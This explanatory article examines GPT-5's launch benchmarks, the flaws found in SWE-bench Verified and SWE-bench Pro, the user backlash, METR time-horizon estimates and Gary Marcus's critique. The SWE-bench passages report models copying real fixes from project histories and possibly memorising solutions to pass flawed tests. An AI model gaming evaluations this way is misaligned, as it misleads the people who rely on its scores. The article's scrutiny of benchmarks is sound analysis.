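About 82 of the 138 audited tasks (59.4%) were flawed. If correct solutions fail on all of them, a model can fairly solve at most about 418 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which puts the highest honest score at roughly 84%.

GPT-5's 74.9% was well below that, so the benchmark still had room to separate models in August 2025, especially on the hard tasks. In Vals AI's later run, GPT-5 scored 69.0% overall. It solved 84% of the tasks rated at less than 15 minutes of an engineer's time, but only 26% of the 42 tasks rated at one to four hours.

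By September 2026, the top score was 97.0%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That is 485 tasks, so if the estimate of 82 is right, Opus 5 passed at least 67 tasks with flawed tests or descriptions. It may have memorized the solutions, or it might have guessed what the tests require from the conventions of the surrounding code. Scores above 84% were always possible, since OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible" and o3 may have solved some of them in some of its 64 runs. Still, a rise from 84% to 97% is poor evidence of better programming.

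### SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that also failed

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a harder coding test, appeared in September 2025, a month after the launch. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI training, built it from 1,865 tasks in 41 codebases and left out trivial edits. The reference solutions average 107 lines of code across four files. To limit contamination, the team chose public projects with licences that discourage commercial reuse and bought private code from startups.

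GPT-5 came first on the 731 public tasks, scoring 23.3% at medium effort. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public* lists Claude Opus 4.1 at 22.7%, with a margin of error of about three points on each score, so this was another tie. On the private code, GPT-5 scored 14.9% and Opus 4.1 scored 17.8%.

The fall from 74.9% to 23.3% makes GPT-5 look worse than it was. Scale AI had capped each attempt at 50 turns and $2. Under those limits, 73% of the high-effort GPT-5 failures analyzed ended without a submitted solution. Scale AI later allowed 250 turns and removed the cost cap. GPT-5 at high effort then scored 36.3% in the initial results (Scale AI, *SWE-Bench Pro*) and 41.8% on the later leaderboard (Scale Labs, *SWE-Bench Pro*). Claude Sonnet 4's score rose even more, from 17.6% to 42.7%.

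OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks. The audit most often found that the tests barely checked the feature the model was asked to build. In one task, the original developers had written a "not one of" check that behaved like "one of", and the benchmark had copied their mistaken tests, so a correct solution would fail.

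OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reached a similar conclusion. An automated review with a final human check marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a panel of engineers marked 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the test. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test in mid-June 2026 because some models copied the real fix from a project's history of changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

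By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 23.3% matches GPT-5's score under the tight limits. GPT-5's own score rose 18.5 points with higher effort and looser limits, so a good part of the overall rise may not come from better models.

### The top scores now

| Test | OpenAI's claim, August 2025 | Best score by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 94.6% | 100% (Grok 4 Heavy; GPT-5 pro with Python) |
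| GPQA Diamond | 88.4% | 97% (Epoch AI's tests) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% | 97.0% (Claude Opus 5, in Vals AI's tests) |
| MMMU | 84.2% | at least 84.2% |
| HealthBench Hard | 46.2% | at least 46.2% |

GPT-5's scores are only lower bounds for the last two tests. Newer models have probably passed it on MMMU, but it is less clear whether they have on HealthBench Hard. The 2026 scores there for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 (32.0%) are lower than GPT-5's, but those models ran without extended thinking and their scores include the correction for length.

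Vals AI has archived SWE-bench Verified as saturated and no longer runs it on new models. The top three models in its results are within 0.8 points of each other, about the standard error of a single score at that level. Epoch AI still lists the test, with a best score of 83%. The gap between that score and Vals AI's 97% may come from the harness or from which models each group has run.

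## Why was GPT-5 called a disappointment when its scores were so high?

GPT-5 disappointed people mainly because OpenAI had encouraged them to expect a leap, and the gain over o3, then less than four months old, was modest. Many ChatGPT users also got answers from a much weaker model than the one that produced the benchmark scores. OpenAI made matters worse at the launch with misleading charts, a broken router and the removal of older models without notice. Some critics concluded that AI progress had stalled, but later results contradict that.

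### Two years of waiting for a "PhD-level expert"

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 29 months before GPT-5. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts the delays in between. In December 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-5 was late because it strained OpenAI's computing capacity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap in February 2025. In April he announced a further delay and released o3 and o4-mini.

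Altman then raised expectations further. The night before the launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from Star Wars. On the launch livestream, he compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything" (Smith, 2025, *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?*). Fortune (2025) reports that he also told journalists the model was a "significant step" towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

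Anyone with a ChatGPT account could test the comparison with an expert, and many did. *GPT-5 failed the hype test* (Field, 2025) reports that GPT-5 kept answering that "blueberry" has three b's and labelled a map of the United States with states such as "Krizona" and "New Jefst". Some people blamed the map on an older model that still drew ChatGPT's pictures. A model can score high on GPQA and still make such mistakes, because multiple-choice science questions don't test whether it can count letters. But a human expert who can answer those questions can also count the letters in a word, so the comparison led people to expect all-round competence that the benchmarks did not measure.

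Opinion turned against GPT-5 within hours. On Polymarket, a betting site, the odds that OpenAI would have the best AI model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in an hour. These figures come from *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* (2025) by Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a long-standing critic of large language models.

### Charts that didn't match their numbers

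The livestream included a bar chart of SWE-bench Verified scores with correct labels but wrong bar heights. FlowingData, a site about data visualisation, pointed out that the bar for GPT-5 without thinking (52.8%) was taller than the bar for o3 (69.1%), which was the same height as the bar for GPT-4o (30.8%). The chart therefore made GPT-5 without thinking look better than o3, when it scored much lower, and made o3 look no better than GPT-4o.

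A second chart compared how often models deceived users. GPT-5's bar was labeled 50.0% but was shorter than o3's, which was labeled 47.4%. OpenAI later corrected the 50.0% to 16.5%, so GPT-5's bar should have been shorter, and the error was in its label.

Altman called the episode a "mega chart screwup" and apologised during a Reddit Q&A, according to *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess*. The errors didn't change any of the benchmark scores in OpenAI's written announcement, but they made the presentation look careless, and Marcus wondered whether GPT-5 had drawn the charts itself. His more substantial complaint, in his launch-day post *GPT-5 hot take*, was that OpenAI had left ARC-AGI-2, a test on which GPT-5 trailed Grok 4, out of its livestream. That omission made the list of scores look to him like "marketing rather than science".

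### A weaker model than the one OpenAI tested

The router failed on the first day. Altman wrote the next day that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that, as a result, GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced the post in full. Altman did not say which model had answered people's questions during the outage. *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess* reports that the router kept choosing weaker models unless users added a phrase such as "think harder".

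The outage was probably only part of the problem. In the same post, Altman promised changes to the router's "decision boundary" so that people would get the right model more often. That suggests the router was choosing models poorly even when it worked. He also promised to show users which model was answering and to make it easier to switch thinking on by hand.

Even when the router worked, it could give two people very different products. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, complained that someone who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, and that this might change within a single conversation. In the remarks Willison quotes, Mollick pointed to the Artificial Analysis index, where GPT-5 ranked first at high reasoning effort and below GPT-4.1 at minimal effort.

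Free users were the least likely to see the improvement that the benchmarks measured. In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* (2025), Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that about 98% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users were on the free tier, which did not seem to him to offer extended thinking. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, judged the reasoning model a substantial upgrade over o3, but thought the fast model was not much better than GPT-4o apart from its personality. If he was right, a free user who moved from GPT-4o to the fast model would have noticed little improvement, however well the reasoning model did on AIME.

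Some users suspected that OpenAI was sending their questions to cheaper models to save money. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* offers no proof of that, but argues that users have little reason to trust any company to choose a model for them.

### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed eight older models from ChatGPT without advance notice as it rolled out GPT-5, including GPT-4o, o3 and o3-pro. Old conversations reopened in whichever version of GPT-5 OpenAI considered closest to the model they had used. Developers kept access to the old models through the programming interface, as Willison notes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*.

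The sudden withdrawal of earlier models disrupted how some people worked, and for others it was closer to losing a companion. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Altman relented on 8 August, a day after the launch, and said that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was back for all paying users, with a promise of plenty of notice before any future removal. Altman also admitted that so suddenly withdrawing models people relied on "was a mistake".

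None of OpenAI's headline benchmarks measures what these users missed. GPT-5 scored 90.3 on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, above o3's 87.7, yet Field reports viral complaints that its prose was robotic and cold. Field also preferred GPT-4o's wedding toast to GPT-5's in OpenAI's side-by-side comparison. Some of the change in manner may have been deliberate. A week earlier, OpenAI had said that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency in its users.

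### Was the advance itself small?

Marcus thought GPT-5 was a disappointment, although he allowed that there had been "good progress on many fronts". He called it "the latest incremental advance", barely better than the month-old Grok 4. He also argued that, like its predecessors, it still broke the rules of chess, got the parts of objects wrong in pictures and made things up.

Marcus attributed all these failures to language models doing badly on problems unlike those in their training data. He cited a new Arizona State University study that called step-by-step reasoning in such models "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. He thought this weakness explained why no company had achieved the leap people expected from GPT-5, and that more scaling would not fix it.

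His main benchmark evidence was ARC-AGI-2. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public attempted each one, and at least two solved it without training. Official scores come from tasks that the organisers don't publish, so a model can't simply have memorised the answers.

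On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 scored 9.9% and Grok 4 scored 16%, or about 12 and 19 tasks solved out of 120. The 6.1-point gap has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so it could be due to chance. Grok 4 was also expensive, at $2 to $4 per task. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, the two models were nearly tied, at 66.7% for Grok 4 and 65.7% for GPT-5, and GPT-5 cost about half as much (The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*). These results support Marcus's view that GPT-5 was "part of the pack", but they are weak evidence that it was worse than Grok 4 at reasoning.

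Wildeford and Mowshowitz agreed that GPT-5 wasn't a giant leap but drew milder conclusions. Mowshowitz called it "a good, but not great, model". Wildeford thought it disappointing only to people with unrealistic expectations, because its scores were almost exactly in line with past trends. After OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, some people expected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, to bring extremely fast progress through 2025. Wildeford thought the launch counted against that theory, because GPT-5 should have been much better if it were right.

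### Measured from GPT-4, the step was large

Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 takes a measure that works for both, and most tests that suited older models were saturated by 2025. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, uses one called the time horizon. It first estimates how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

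*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works, and a model with that horizon can still fail some two-hour jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

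Epoch AI used these estimates to compare the generations. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. On that measure, GPT-5 continued the long-run trend. Epoch AI also found dramatic improvements on ordinary benchmarks in both periods. That comparison, which Epoch AI itself called naive, is weaker because it used well-known tests that the earlier model had struggled with, so a big gain was likely in either period.

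The two multiples are less exact than they look, because METR has since revised its estimates. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours.

| Model | Release | Original estimate | January 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hr 34 min | 2 hr 1 min |
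| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hr 17 min | 3 hr 34 min |

On the revised figures, GPT-5's horizon is about 61 times GPT-4's. METR didn't test GPT-3 again, but if its old estimate still holds, the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 falls from 36 times to about 23. Which gain is larger therefore depends on which set of tasks METR used. The revised uncertainty range for GPT-5 alone is about two to eight hours. METR also corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). That correction probably explains why Epoch AI now lists GPT-5 at 3 hours 23 minutes.

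The table also helps to explain why such a large gain felt small. OpenAI had already released most of it in other models. GPT-5's original estimate is about 1.5 times o3's, which is roughly what METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months predicts for the short gap between them. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) lists six models that OpenAI released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5. Wildeford thought OpenAI should have given the name GPT-5 to o1, because reasoning models were the real change of method.

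Frequent releases don't explain every user's reaction. Willison points out that many people had kept using GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default, and so had missed the progress in reasoning models. For them GPT-5 could have been a big improvement, but only when the router sent their prompts to the reasoning model.

### Did progress hit a wall?

The launch prompted articles such as the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?*. Mowshowitz argued that a botched launch had created a false impression of stalled progress. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* he quoted the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought frontier models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

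Results since then support Mowshowitz. Epoch AI's page on GPT-5 compares its scores with the best as of November 2026. FrontierMath Tier 4, in the table, is a set of research-level mathematics problems.

| Test | GPT-5 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10% | 96% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 22% | 100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 55% |
| METR time horizon | 3 hr 23 min | 17 hr 25 min |

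GPT-5 ranked first on Epoch AI's capabilities index at its release and now ranks 71st. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 soon began to improve, and by early December 2025, four months after the launch, the best commercial model verified by ARC Prize, the test's organiser, had scored 37.6%. Companies may have trained their models on similar puzzles, so a score of 96% doesn't prove an equally large gain in general reasoning. But models also made big gains on quite different tests over the same period.

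The time horizon grew about fivefold. Spread over the 15 months to November 2026, that is one doubling about every six and a half months, close to the long-run rate. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the 17-hour figure is rough, but it is still hard to reconcile with a plateau that began in August 2025.

Progress after GPT-5 came through many modest releases, much as it had before. In January 2026, Willison described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which he dated to the previous November, as incremental improvements that nevertheless crossed a threshold, allowing models to solve many much harder coding problems. An incremental model can therefore be a poor reason to expect a slowdown.

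### Marcus's narrower claim

In August 2025 Marcus himself described the wall as "real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others", which is a more limited claim than "AI has stopped improving". He concluded that AGI would not come from pure scaling, which means making language models larger and training them on more data without adding other kinds of component. Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols like those in ordinary computer programs.

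GPT-5 was a poor test of that claim. Wildeford doubted that OpenAI yet had the computing power to train a model ten times the scale of GPT-4.5, and he took GPT-5's speed as a sign that it was built on a smaller model. Its gains probably came largely from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A modest result from a model that wasn't a big scale-up is weak evidence of what a big scale-up would do. But Wildeford also noted that if OpenAI had passed over GPT-4.5 as a base because its extra size didn't help, that would suggest falling returns from scale, which would favour Marcus.

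Marcus has since claimed vindication. In his September 2025 New York Times essay *How to Rethink A.I.*, he wrote that scaling had worked for a while before it began to falter. In May 2026 he called Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the "biggest advance since GPT-4", but he credited its 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of conventional code as well as its language model. He has also complained that people misremember his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which he says was never about the upper limits of AI.

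Whether he is right depends heavily on what counts as neurosymbolic. Almost any coding agent runs programs and searches files, and if that counts, nearly all progress in coding agents would support him. The argument fits competition mathematics less well, since GPT-5 scored so highly on AIME without tools. The 96% on ARC-AGI-2 also counts against his August 2025 claim that the failure to generalise was "principled", because he had used that test as evidence. But Epoch AI's list of top scores doesn't separate the effect of larger models from that of reasoning training or tools, so it can't settle the dispute about pure scaling.

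Marcus's recent criticism is more about money and reliability. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, from November 2026, he grants that there is "an argument that things are improving" but doubts they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars companies are investing.
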